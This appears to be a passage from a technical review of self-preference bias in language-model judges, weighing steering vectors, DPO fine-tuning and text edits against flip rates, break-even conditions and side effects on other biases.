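With g at 0.8 and a at 0.7, this is 63%. If Llama is also right 80% of the time, it is 50%. So a panel that is accurate overall can be useless for deciding who is right when the judge disagrees with it. The formula treats all disagreements alike, and the real errors surely aren't independent, but it shows that 43.8% accuracy on these cases is compatible with 80.2% overall.

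Now take 100 illegitimate cases. Before steering, Llama agreed with people on about 56 of them. A vector that flips 97% of the verdicts, regardless of who was right, leaves Llama in agreement with people in

0.97 × 43.8 + 0.03 × 56.2 ≈ 44 cases

Steering would then have lowered Llama's agreement with people on these pairs from 56% to 44%. The margin of error on the 44% is 12 to 17 points either way, so the sample is too small to conclude that steering made Llama's verdicts worse. But the 97% measures how fully the vector brought Llama into line with the gold judges, so it isn't evidence that steering made the verdicts better.

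The human verdicts may be noisy too. One-sentence summaries of the same article are often about equally good, and people who find two summaries equally good will agree with any panel about half the time. If that explains the result, neither Llama's original choice nor the flipped one is a serious error. The labels are much better on the legitimate cases, where the CAA vectors overturned most of the verdicts that people supported.

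### Several directions, or mixed examples

Barzdukas and colleagues think Llama's representation of self-preference is at least partly linear, because adding a vector flipped so many illegitimate verdicts under both prompts. But the same vectors also disturbed the other two groups, so the researchers suggest that self-preference involves several directions or a nonlinear structure, and that legitimate self-preference and unbiased agreement may have their own directions.

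A high flip rate does not by itself show that a steering vector acts on self-preference, because the judge has only two answers and a vector that favors one of them can change verdicts for unrelated reasons. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) intervened on the activations of 41 judges and found that steering flipped about 67% of verdicts, although it did not target self-preference. Flip rates support the claim that changing an activation changes the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish this from the claim that the judge used that activation when it reached the verdict on its own, which flip rates do not support.

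G. found that steering along an entropy direction could make Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct claim or deny writing nearly every summary, although no single direction explained much of the variation in its normal answers. G. concludes that the model spreads the signal for authorship over several partly redundant features. Self-preference could also involve several directions, but this evidence is indirect because the experiment tested self-recognition.

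A simpler explanation is that the vectors weren't built to preserve legitimate self-preference, since neither the apparent CAA contrast nor the optimized loss included it. If a linear method fails without the relevant examples, we can't infer a nonlinear structure from that failure.

The examples may also have mixed bias with uncertainty, as Roytburg and colleagues later warned. Under their matched-answer control, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the steered model, mostly shows little excess preference for its own losing answers:

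| Task | Picks its own losing answer | Excess over the control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness questions | 37.6% | 9.1 |
| Translation | 42.4% | 3.1 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 33.5% | −7.6 |

On some of these tasks, there is no self-preference for a vector to remove. The excess also depends on the rival model. On everyday requests, it was 14.8 points when Gemma-2-9B wrote the reference answers and 5.2 points when Qwen2.5-7B wrote them. Nobody has run the control for Llama's news summaries against GPT-3.5's, so the share of real favoritism among the steered verdicts is unknown.

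But uncertainty alone doesn't explain the flip rates. If the CAA vectors had only affected verdicts Llama was unsure about, there should have been more flips among the unbiased agreements, unless Llama was much surer of those. The filter had also removed many of the closest calls. A push away from Llama's summary explains the CAA pattern better, and uncertainty would help explain why a small push was enough.

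A control experiment could help show whether the vector is specific to self-preference. Researchers would steer Llama while it compares summaries by GPT-3.5 and a third model, using pairs where Llama wrongly prefers the third model's summary. If the vector corrects these verdicts as often as it corrects wrong verdicts in favor of Llama's own summaries, it isn't a self-preference vector. It might still be useful for bringing Llama's verdicts closer to the gold judges' preferences in general.

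### Later work on other judges

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with another judge or another task. Barzdukas and colleagues also measured the bias on APPS, a set of programming problems, and found that Llama picked its own solutions far more often than the gold judges picked them. They didn't test steering there. The positive results therefore come from one model with 8 billion parameters, one rival and one kind of summary.

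Steering studies of other biases suggest checks that a replication should include. Xu and colleagues built their vectors from the same answers with and without a misleading cue, so the activations differed mostly in the response to the cue. They also tested the vectors on held-out examples, tried the vector for one bias on another, and limited the steering strength so that the judge still ranked the answers in much the same order. *Breaking the Mirror* reports none of these checks and no comparison with random vectors.

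Two models' summaries differ in more than authorship, so self-preference doesn't allow the same clean pairing. With the aware prompt, though, a researcher could show Llama the same two summaries twice with the labels swapped and build a vector from the difference in activations. That vector would capture the effect of the stated author, not quality, but it might have no effect on unlabeled text.

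*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found the same lack of selectivity when steering against sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whatever the user believes. The researchers built a vector from the difference between average activations and used it to steer models away from agreeing. To test whether the vector was specific, they had users take both sides of each issue. On matters of opinion with no favored side, steering reduced agreement by 92% for one side and 75% for the other, as intended. But it also reduced agreement with correct statements of fact, including that the Earth is round, by 20%. The vector worked against agreement in general, much as the CAA vectors worked against Llama's own summaries in general.

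Mukherjee and Sitaram's results suggest a more selective approach. On a benchmark in which the better-looking answer is the worse one, 50 judges matched human judgments only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier using the same judges' activations matched them 84.6% of the time, and this fell to 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. The activations contained information about the better answer that the judges' verdicts didn't reflect.

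A classifier of this kind assesses each pair separately, so it could overturn Llama's verdict on the trams and keep the one on the dinosaur. A fixed vector pushes every pair the same way. The classifier needs human labels for training, and it showed no advantage on two tasks in which the judge scored one answer at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram didn't test it on self-preference, where the disputed pairs also have the least reliable labels.

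## Whether the corrected judge underrates itself

A correction can make a judge fairer, push it toward the other author's text or scramble its verdicts, and the flip rates differ in each case. Removing only favoritism would flip illegitimate self-preference and little else. A pure push away from the judge's own text would also flip legitimate self-preference, but not unbiased agreement, where the judge has already chosen the other text. Scrambling would flip about half of the verdicts in every group.

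Under the prompt without authorship labels, the CAA vector's flip rates for the three groups (97%, 87% and 23%) are close to what a pure push would produce. The optimized vector's rates (97%, 47% and 50%) look more like disruption. DPO (49%, 11% and 8%) comes closest to removing only favoritism, but it removed only about half of it.

### A hundred verdicts

The effect on a judge's overall accuracy depends on how many verdicts fall into each group. For example, a judge might give 100 verdicts, of which 30 are illegitimate self-preference, 40 are legitimate self-preference and 30 are unbiased agreement. It would agree with the gold judges 70 times, and it would pick its own text 70 times, when 40 would be right.

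The CAA vector corrects 29.1 of the 30 illegitimate verdicts. It also overturns 34.8 legitimate verdicts and 6.9 agreements, which leaves 57.4 of the 100 verdicts right. The judge picks its own text only 13 times. The table shows the same calculation for the other treatments.

| Judge | Verdicts that match the panel | Picks its own text | Picks it when it is better | Picks it when it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
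| Untreated | 70 | 70 | 100% | 50% |
| DPO | 78 | 53 | 89% | 30% |
| Optimized vector | 65 | 37 | 53% | 27% |
| CAA vector | 57 | 13 | 13% | 13% |
| Always rejects its own text | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The CAA judge does slightly worse than a judge that always rejects its own text. It picks its own text equally often whether or not the panel prefers that text, so its verdicts no longer provide any information about the panel's preference.

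The optimized vector's result is more misleading. The vector brings the judge's self-selection to 37, very close to the correct 40, but increases the number of wrong judgments from 30 to 35. A reader who saw only the self-selection rate would count the vector as a success.

(The untreated judge's 100% is a product of the setup. Barzdukas and colleagues had no group for pairs in which Llama wrongly rejected its own summary, so the example has none either.)

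### Telling self-deprecation from poor judgment

A judge that rejects its own better text may be penalizing its own work, or it may have become bad at judging anything. The substitution control that Roytburg and colleagues ran on losing answers can separate the two if one applies it to winning answers, which their matching rule allows. The measure would then be

self-deprecation = P(judge picks another model's winning answer) − P(judge picks its own winning answer)

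The panel preferred Llama's summary of the dinosaur article to GPT-3.5's. To test whether the steered Llama underrates itself, a researcher would find a third model's summary that the panel also preferred to GPT-3.5's and have Llama compare the two. Suppose Llama picks its own winning summaries 13% of the time. If it picks the third model's winning summaries 80% of the time, it has a 67-point bias against itself. If it picks those only 13% of the time too, the vector has made Llama favor GPT-3.5's style or one of the two positions in the prompt, rather than underrate itself in particular. Nobody appears to have run this test on a corrected judge.

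### When a correction breaks even

Let a, b and c be the numbers of illegitimate, legitimate and agreement verdicts, and let f with the matching letter be the share of each that the treatment flips. The judge ends up closer to the panel only if

a·f_a > b·f_b + c·f_c

In the example, the CAA vector gains 29.1 verdicts and loses 41.7, while DPO gains 14.7 and loses 6.8.

The numbers a, b and c depend on how good the judge's own texts are. Let A again be the share of pairs in which the judge's text is better, and I the rate at which the untreated judge picks its own text when it is worse. If the untreated judge always picks its own text when that text is better, as in the example, then a = (1 − A)·I, b = A and c = (1 − A)·(1 − I). Putting these into the condition gives

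A / (1 − A) < [I·f_a − (1 − I)·f_c] / f_b

With I at 0.5, the CAA vector helps only if the judge's own text is better in fewer than 30% of pairs. The limit is 33% for the optimized vector and 65% for DPO. The next table shows the share of verdicts that match the panel's for a weak, a middling and a strong writer.

| Judge's own text is better in | Untreated | CAA vector | Optimized vector | DPO |
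|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of pairs | 60% | 72% | 69% | 74% |
| 40% of pairs | 70% | 57% | 65% | 78% |
| 70% of pairs | 85% | 35% | 59% | 83% |

The same vector can therefore improve a judge that compares its answers with a stronger model's and make it much worse when the rival is weaker. Developers usually want their strongest model as the judge, the case shown in the table's bottom row. The table holds the flip rates constant, but a judge would probably be more confident in its legitimate verdicts against a weak rival, so fewer of them would flip.

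The example also makes the treatments look better than they should, because it assumes 30 illegitimate verdicts. In the actual study, the human check implies that illegitimate cases made up only 11% to 22% of the pairs. If Llama picked its own summary about as often as in the team's first attempt (77.5%), the same check implies roughly 14 illegitimate verdicts, 63 legitimate ones and 23 agreements in every hundred. The CAA vector would then lower Llama's agreement with the panel from 86% to about 39%, and even DPO would lower it slightly, to 84%.

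All of this takes the panel's word for which summary is better. If the goal is agreement with people, each flip has to be weighted by how often people side with the panel in that group. Call that rate g. A flip toward the panel's choice gains g and loses 1 − g, so its average value is 2g − 1, and the condition becomes

a·f_a·(2g_a − 1) > b·f_b·(2g_b − 1) + c·f_c·(2g_c − 1)

People agreed with the panel on only 43.8% of the illegitimate cases, so the left side is negative. A treatment can then break even only if it flips mainly the verdicts that people also reject. In the 100-verdict example, DPO would lower agreement with people from 78% to 71% if its flips were unrelated to which summary people preferred. Under the same assumption, the panel would have to be right in about 67% of the disputed cases for DPO to break even. DPO may well have taught Llama something about quality, in which case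 the result would be better, but the published flip rates can't show whether it did.

### A judge with nothing to correct

If a judge has no excess self-preference, pushing it away from its own text can only create a bias. On multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own losing answers 35.5% of the vote and other models' losing answers almost exactly as much. If a vector lowered the first figure to 20% and left the second unchanged, the developer could report that illegitimate self-preference had fallen by 44%, even though the vector had created a 15-point bias against Llama's own answers.

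Accuracy would usually fall as well. If the judge's confidence is well calibrated, a verdict it gives with a probability of 0.6 is right 60% of the time, and reversing it lowers that to 40%. A push reverses only verdicts for the judge's own text, and each of those was more likely to be right than wrong.

Judges that guess are an exception. If a judge picks at random and its own answers are better only 8% of the time, always rejecting them would raise its accuracy from 50% to 92%. It would be relying on the fact that the author is a weak model, and it would still be wrong every time that model wrote the better answer.

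Judges with nothing to correct, or with the opposite bias, seem to be common. When Chae and colleagues had models score story elements without labels, the eight judges that could discriminate between selections showed an average self-preference of 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. For originality, they scored their own selections 0.13 points too low. Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in the steering experiments, picked its own answer in both orders in only 2% of pairs of equal quality, against a baseline of 8%. (It also narrowly failed their competence check.)

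The usual ways of reporting improvement can hide the damage. Yang and colleagues measure the success of their structured prompt as

improvement = (β before − β after) / β before

LongCat-Flash-Chat started at a β of 0.307 and improved by 69.9%, which leaves a small positive bias. But a treatment that moved β from 0.307 to −0.307 would count as a 200% improvement, although the judge would be as unfair as before. Calculating improvement from the absolute value of β after treatment would avoid this. The four judges tested with the prompt all favored themselves, so its effect on the judges that already underrate their own work is unknown.

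### Tuning the strength

The simplest remedy is weaker steering. Steering that shifts all verdicts equally flips the least confident ones first, so increasing its strength helps only while the next verdict to flip is more likely to be illegitimate than legitimate. If the judge was equally confident in both kinds, weaker steering flips fewer of each but in the same proportion.

Barzdukas and colleagues report flip rates at only one steering strength. For other strengths they plot average probabilities, from which we can't tell how many verdicts changed. This makes the 49% for DPO and the 97% for the CAA vector hard to compare. At a strength where the CAA vector corrected 49% of the illegitimate verdicts, it might also have flipped few of the legitimate ones. In that case, DPO would appear more selective only because its effect was weaker.

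On other tasks, weaker steering has not always been safer. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested several ways of making a model catch hazards it had missed. At strength 1, one vector corrected five errors and broke five correct answers, while at strength 10 it corrected 19 and broke four. Even at strength 10, the model still missed 76% of those hazards. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which used medical questions, applying the same steering to every input lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, and the answers shifted toward a single option. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), practitioners currently choose the strength by trial and error.

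Xu and colleagues did use a rule for steering, choosing the strength that moved scores the most while at least 93% of the outputs remained valid and the ranking of the answers stayed similar. The resulting strengths ranged from about 2 to 76, depending on the bias and the layer. But this rule wouldn't prevent self-deprecation, because a vector that took two points off each of the judge's own answers would leave the order of those answers unchanged. A suitable rule for self-preference would limit how many legitimate verdicts steering may flip.

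A developer who knows which text is the judge's own can also get a uniform shift without steering, by requiring a probability of, for example, 0.6 before that text wins. This method needs only the judge's output probabilities, and it is a baseline that any steering vector should outperform.

### Steering only when the judge is biased

Conditional steering tries to leave correct verdicts alone by switching the vector on for some inputs only. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, developed a version of this for refusals. A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones, such as naming two countries that use the euro. They added a second vector c, the condition vector, which captures how the activations for harmful prompts differ from those for harmless ones:

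h′ = h + f·α·v

Here f is 1 if the activations h are similar enough to their own projection onto c, and 0 otherwise. For example, if h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the cosine similarity is 0.6. The model is steered if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. A search over layers and thresholds finds the setting that best separates the two kinds of prompt.

With a judge, the difficulty is choosing when to steer. The easiest condition is to apply the CAA vector only when the untreated judge has just picked its own text. In the 100-verdict example, this would protect all 30 agreements and raise accuracy from 57% to 64%, still short of the untreated judge's 70%. The vector would still flip legitimate verdicts, because they meet the condition too.

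To do better, the condition has to distinguish illegitimate from legitimate self-preference. Suppose a detector fires on a share t of the illegitimate verdicts and a share u of the legitimate ones. Steering when it fires pays off if

t·29.1 > u·34.8

or if t is at least 1.2 times u. That is a low bar. A detector with t at 0.8 and u at 0.3 would bring accuracy to 83%. But with 14 illegitimate and 63 legitimate verdicts, the more likely mix in the actual study, t would have to be four times u.

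Telling the two kinds of verdict apart requires knowing which text is better. A developer with a good enough detector could reverse the verdicts it flags, or send those pairs to an uninvolved judge, and wouldn't need the steering vector.

Xu and colleagues come closest to such a detector. They used a judge's activations to predict whether a misleading cue would make the judge lower its score. On three held-out benchmarks, their predictor ranked a failure above a sound verdict 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model given only the text. They call conditional steering a natural extension but didn't try it. No published study appears to have steered a judge only when it showed signs of self-preference. Their predictor also relied on labels from matched answers with and without the cue, which aren't available for self-preference.

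Other methods vary the strength instead of switching the vector on and off. *Dr. No* (2026), which trains nothing but steers models to decline unanswerable questions about images, multiplies the vector by a gate between 0 and 1 that rises with the evidence in the activations. MERA, a method that *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes, uses a probe to predict how likely the model is to be wrong. It then makes the smallest change v that brings this prediction down to a chosen limit:

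minimize ‖v‖² subject to p̂(h + v) ≤ α

If the predicted error p̂ is already below the limit α, the best v is zero and the model runs without steering. MERA improved accuracy more than CAA on tasks with known answers. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which also adjusts the strength for each input, mostly did better than MERA at reducing toxic text without a loss of general ability. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026), which intervenes only when a chain of reasoning begins to drift, also outperformed constant steering. These results make selective steering worth trying on judges, but in each case the researchers had a clearer signal of when to intervene than anyone has for self-preference.

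A judge can also review its own verdict and change it only if it finds a bias. Yin and colleagues tested this with fabricated citations that made wrong answers look authoritative. Claude Opus 4.6 was initially wrong in 106 of 500 cases. Reviewing its verdicts corrected 28 of these errors and introduced no new ones. A warning before the first verdict corrected 62 and, judging by the overall accuracy, introduced about three, so it was much more useful here. Review could easily be the more useful method against self-preference, because the text that triggers that bias is often the better one.

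### Training on all three kinds of verdict

Training can teach a judge which verdicts to keep as well as which to change. DPO, which used all three groups of examples, was more selective than the optimized vector, which used only one. This is the best available evidence that the choice of examples matters, but the two treatments also differ in method and strength, which could also explain the result.

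Adding the missing examples to the vector's training would probably help less than it helped DPO. To the extent that a fixed vector shifts all verdicts by the same amount, legitimate examples can only reduce that shift. DPO changes the weights, so the judge can learn to respond differently to the trams and the dinosaur. A researcher could test this by training both on the same three groups, varying the strength of each method, and plotting the number of verdicts corrected against the number broken. DPO is more selective only if it breaks fewer verdicts for the same number of corrections.

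### What to measure

A report of success should begin with the number of verdicts in all four cells before and after treatment, including the pairs in which the judge wrongly rejects its own text. Readers can use these counts to work out the accuracy, the net bias and the break-even point for their own mix of pairs. Flip rates alone aren't enough for this because they leave out the size of each group.

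Studies should report the substitution control alongside the counts, for both winning and losing texts, on articles not used to build the correction. The rivals should include both better and worse writers than the judge, because a correction that helps against better writers can do harm against worse ones. Where people disagree with the panel as often as they did here, human verdicts on the disputed pairs are more useful than additional pairs labeled by models.

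Researchers should also have the treated judge compare texts by two other models. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test of their structured prompt and found that the judges still picked the clearly better of two answers about as often as before. If a treatment lowers accuracy on pairs by other models, it has damaged the judge's general ability. If that accuracy stays the same but the judge rejects its own winning texts more often than comparable texts by others, the treatment has made it underrate itself.

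## Whether the bias moves to other cues

A correction can remove one source of self-preference while the judge still reaches the same verdict for another reason. It can also change verdicts that have nothing to do with authorship. People call both effects "shifting the bias", but each requires a different test.

| What may happen after a correction | Example with Llama's tram summary | Evidence that it has happened |
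|---|---|---|
| The judge finds its own text by a deeper cue | Llama stops responding to its wording but identifies the summary by its emphasis on the inquiry | The judge still recognizes and favors its text when both texts have the same style |
| The judge favors a feature its own texts tend to have | Llama no longer identifies the summary but favors its habitual style | Another model's text with that feature gains as much |
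| The judge handles unrelated cues differently | Llama now favors the shorter summary, or the one shown second | Verdicts on pairs by two other models change |

### Removing one cue from the text

Mahbub and Feng's *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* edits the texts being judged but not the judge, so it shows what happens when one cue disappears. Models answered multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words and gave a short reason for each answer. They then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. The harmful cases are those in which the judge's own answer was wrong.

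In the first experiment, an uninvolved model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five of the original judges became less likely to pick their own wrong answers. People who compared the edited and unedited answers found no difference in quality, and the edits had much less effect on judges that hadn't written the answer. Four further judges give an idea of the size of the effect:

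| Judge | Picks its own wrong answer, before → after | Identifies its own text, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73% → 66% | 8% → 7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71% → 68% | 67% → 66% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72% → 69% | 76% → 73% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39% → 36% | 46% → 43% |

Most of the harmful preference remained after the edit. Mistral's results are also hard to explain by self-recognition, because the model almost never identified its own text but still picked its own wrong answer in about three quarters of the harmful cases.

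The second experiment was meant to remove the style cue altogether by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. This increased both self-recognition and harmful self-preference. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge relies on content and picks the answer it agrees with.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Suppose style and agreement simply add up:

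log-odds of picking its own answer = δ + S + B

δ is the quality gap, S is the advantage from familiar style and B is the advantage from agreement. If S is positive, setting it to zero should lower the self-preference, even if B keeps it well above zero. For self-preference to rise, something else has to change. The judge may give more weight to agreement when the styles match, or the paraphrase may have made the rival's answer worse.

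The second possibility matters because the two experiments edited different texts. One put synonyms into the judge's answer and the other replaced the rival's answer with a paraphrase, so a general penalty for edited text would produce both results. The checks with people and uninvolved judges make such a penalty unlikely for the synonyms, but Mahbub and Feng describe no such checks for the paraphrases. Familiarity alone can't explain both results, since a rival's answer in the judge's own words should be more predictable to the judge and therefore more attractive.

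The researchers also tested whether judges favor their own style over their own answers. They paired the judge's original, wrong choice with the rival's reasoning, and the rival's correct choice with reasoning written by the judge. The three stronger judges tended to switch to the correct choice, which the researchers interpreted as the judges preferring their own style. But a strong model's argument for a right answer is likely to be better than a weaker model's argument for a wrong one, so the judges may have switched because the argument was better.

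A correction inside the judge could remove its response to style without changing its response to agreement. A vector that stops Llama from responding to its own phrasing wouldn't change its judgment that the inquiry is the main news about the trams. If Llama favors any summary that leads with the inquiry, regardless of who wrote it, the problem is that judgment rather than self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues' substitution control can test for this if the substitute makes the same claim as the judge's own text.

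Mahbub and Feng argue that eliminating self-preference completely would require separating a judge's verdicts from its own view of what is correct. That would be a strange goal, because a judge needs such a view. On questions with a known answer, if a judge agrees with a wrong answer, the sensible remedy is to use a more accurate judge or give the judge the answer key.

### Style without recognition

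A judge can also respond to its own style without being able to identify it as its own. In a second task, Mahbub and Feng had an uninvolved model rewrite the judges' faulty programs in a different coding style and checked that the programs' output stayed the same. Recognition and preference didn't always change together.

When Llama-3.3-70B compared its programs with GPT-3.5 Turbo's, its accuracy on the harmful cases rose from 23% to 55%, while its self-recognition stayed at about 14%. By contrast, when Llama-3.1-70B compared its programs with GPT-4o's, its self-recognition fell from 26% to 17%, but its accuracy stayed at 37%. Judging from the percentages, the first comparison covered only about 20 problems and the second about 40, so either result could be partly chance. There was also no check of whether the rewritten programs looked worse to an uninvolved judge.

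If the pattern is real, it fits the perplexity account. A judge's preference for other models in its family could persist in the same way, because a correction fitted to one model's outputs might not remove it. A study could check this by correcting Llama-3.1-8B on its own summaries, then testing it on summaries by Llama-3.3-70B and by an unrelated model of similar ability.

### What happens when the prompt names the author

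A judge can also get information about authorship from the prompt. In Chae and colleagues' story-element study, ten models chose from a shared pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Each model picked the 20 most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. All ten then scored the resulting 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether the story was worth telling.

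Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. The gaps ranged from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. But nearly every other judge rated Kimi's selections highly too. To account for such differences, the researchers fitted a model of the form

score = judge's usual level + selector's quality + selection's quality + b·own

where "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. For the eight judges that could discriminate between selections, the average b of 0.003 had a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

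That result is for the average judge. When the researchers included all ten judges and let b vary between them, b averaged 0.18 (interval −0.08 to 0.44), with a standard deviation of 0.41 across judges. Some judges may therefore favor their own selections, and others may disfavor them.

The blind result also limits how widely the agreement explanation applies. Each model had chosen the elements it considered most useful, so we might expect it to agree with its own choices later, but many of those choices weren't very stable. Two 20-element selections by GPT-5.5 shared about 12 elements on average, while two by Mistral Large 3 shared only about three, compared with the two expected by chance. A wrong answer to a reading question probably reflects a firmer opinion than one of these selections does.

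For the labeled test, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of selections for each judge. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had given the two almost equal scores. The judge saw one selection at a time. The prompt called it either "your own selection" or the selection of "another language model", and each selection appeared under both labels. Scores were 0.43 points higher when the selection was labeled as the judge's own. The true author made a difference of only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant.

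The next table compares each judge's labeled scores with the scores it gave without labels.

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
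| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Averaged over the ten judges, the first label raised scores by 0.15 points and the second lowered them by 0.28, so about two thirds of the effect is a penalty for the other author. Some of that penalty may be a reaction to language models rather than to other authors in general, because only the second label mentions a language model. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges rated text lower when its label named a language model than when it named a human. A third label, such as "another person", would help separate the two effects.

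The researchers repeated the test with research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24 relative to the other label, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The effect is smaller on this task than in the earlier test.

A correction fitted to unlabeled text could easily miss self-preference triggered by author labels. If a judge shows no self-preference without labels, the training examples contain nothing to correct, and the 0.43-point gap will appear when a prompt names the author. A correction could also overcorrect. Taking 0.43 points off the judge's own work would cancel the gap in labeled comparisons but penalize that work by the same amount in unlabeled ones.

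Authorship labels are common in self-refinement, where a model evaluates and revises what the prompt presents as its own draft. A developer who controls the prompt can often remove the label, which is much simpler than changing the judge. When the label has to stay, the correction needs examples that carry these labels, including some false ones so that the judge can't treat the label as a guide to quality.

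Barzdukas and colleagues could check for transfer by applying the steering vector from their unlabeled prompt to the same summaries with labels. If the verdicts still depended on the label as much as before, the vector would not have reduced that part of the bias.

### How separate the biases are inside a judge

A steering vector aimed at one bias will also affect others if the judge's representations of them overlap. Xu and colleagues measured this overlap for their seven kinds of cue: claimed source, length, other reviewers' opinions, citations, tone, claims about revision, and the author's social identity. They did not include self-preference.

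The experiment used 4,500 questions and gave each answer both favorable and unfavorable cues. For example, a note might claim that most reviewers had rated the answer poorly, or that no human had reviewed it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, each kind of cue changed the activations along roughly three to five main directions. The researchers added or subtracted a vector along only one of these directions at a time. For the three cues in their main comparison, subtraction closed between 52% and 62% of the score gap caused by the cue. The other directions may account for part of the remaining gap, but the researchers didn't test that. If self-preference also involves several directions, subtracting a single vector could remove one component and leave the others.

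The swap test shows how much the vectors for different cues overlap. For each of four unfavorable cues, Xu and colleagues steered the judge on answers without any cue. They used that cue's own vector, the vectors for the other three cues, or random vectors of the same length. The numbers below are Wasserstein distances, which here are roughly the number of points the scores moved on a 1-to-10 scale.

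| Cue | Its own vector | Another cue's vector (average) | Random vector (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Other reviewers' disapproval | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's social identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| No human review | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

A cue's own vector had 2.2 to 2.5 times the effect of another cue's vector, which had about 3 to 4.5 times the effect of a random one. The vectors therefore seem to combine something specific to each cue with something they share.

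All four cues lower scores, so the part the vectors share could partly be a direction for "give a lower score" rather than a general susceptibility to bias. Xu and colleagues correctly argue that the vectors can't consist only of such a direction, since they would then be interchangeable, but the vectors could still share it.

By analogy, a steering vector meant to reduce self-preference might also change scores when the judge wrote none of the texts it is comparing. The evidence for this is indirect. The swap test covered one judge and only added bias, so it didn't measure whether subtracting one cue's vector changes a judge's sensitivity to another cue. It also left out the claimed source of a text, the cue most like authorship.

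### Moving a score and changing a sensitivity

A vector can change many verdicts without changing how strongly the judge responds to length or citations. Take two answers by uninvolved models, and give one of them a fabricated citation. The judge's log-odds of picking the first answer can be written as

ℓ = δ + λ·C

where C is 1 if the first answer has the citation and −1 if the second has it. The judge's sensitivity to citations is λ, or half the difference between the two results.

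Suppose the log-odds of choosing the first answer are 1.4 when it has the citation and 0.2 when the second answer has it, so λ is 0.6. If steering lowers both by 0.5, they become 0.9 and −0.3. The second verdict flips, and the judge now picks whichever answer has the citation. Someone counting verdicts would conclude that authority bias had appeared, although λ is still 0.6. If steering instead changed the log-odds to 1.8 and −0.6, λ would double to 1.2.

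Position works similarly. In the earlier tram example, Llama's log-odds of choosing its own summary were 2.20 when that summary came first and −0.41 when it came second, which gave a text preference (2θ) of 0.90 and a position effect (2β) of 1.30. A vector that only raised the log-odds of answering "2" by 3 would change those log-odds to −0.80 and 2.59, respectively.

The vector would then have changed 2β from 1.30 to −1.70, replacing Llama's preference for the first position with a stronger preference for the second, while 2θ would still be 0.90. Llama would reject its own summary when it came first, which could be mistaken for a successful correction.

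The choice of fine-tuning examples can make a judge sensitive to a new cue. If the judge's own text is longer in 80% of the training pairs and the correct answer is always the other text, the judge can get 80% of the examples right by picking the shorter text and ignoring authorship. A judge that learned this rule would also apply it when comparing other models' texts. Balancing text lengths and including pairs in which the judge's own text should win would make the rule less useful.

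### Side effects in related work

Correcting one bias in a language model can change others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing a model's social stereotypes along one dimension, such as religion, also changed its stereotypes along other dimensions, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The study tested general language models, not judges.

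Soumik found that swapping the order of the answers, the standard remedy for position bias, significantly lowered the accuracy of three of five judges on a set of adversarial examples.

No published intervention on self-preference appears to have been tested for its effect on length bias or authority bias, and there is little evidence on position bias. Barzdukas and colleagues did not report position bias after steering. Panickssery and colleagues reported how often verdicts changed after fine-tuning when the order of the options changed, but most of those fine-tuning runs were meant to strengthen self-recognition.

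Yang and colleagues tested their structured prompt on pairs of answers that clearly differed in quality. That test wouldn't reveal a new sensitivity to length, because a small bias rarely changes which answer a judge prefers when the difference in quality is large.

### A test that would settle it

The test would compare an untreated and a corrected version of a judge that has measurable excess self-preference under the substitution control. The researchers would set the strength of the correction using only self-preference data, then have both versions judge pairs of answers written by other models. Because those pairs contain none of the judge's own text, any difference in how the two versions respond to a cue would be a side effect of the correction.

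JudgeBiasBench, by Zhou and colleagues, has most of the material needed to test whether reducing self-preference moves the bias to other cues. Its 4,504 pairs have human labels, and its cues include length, cited authorities and position. It would need two changes for this test.

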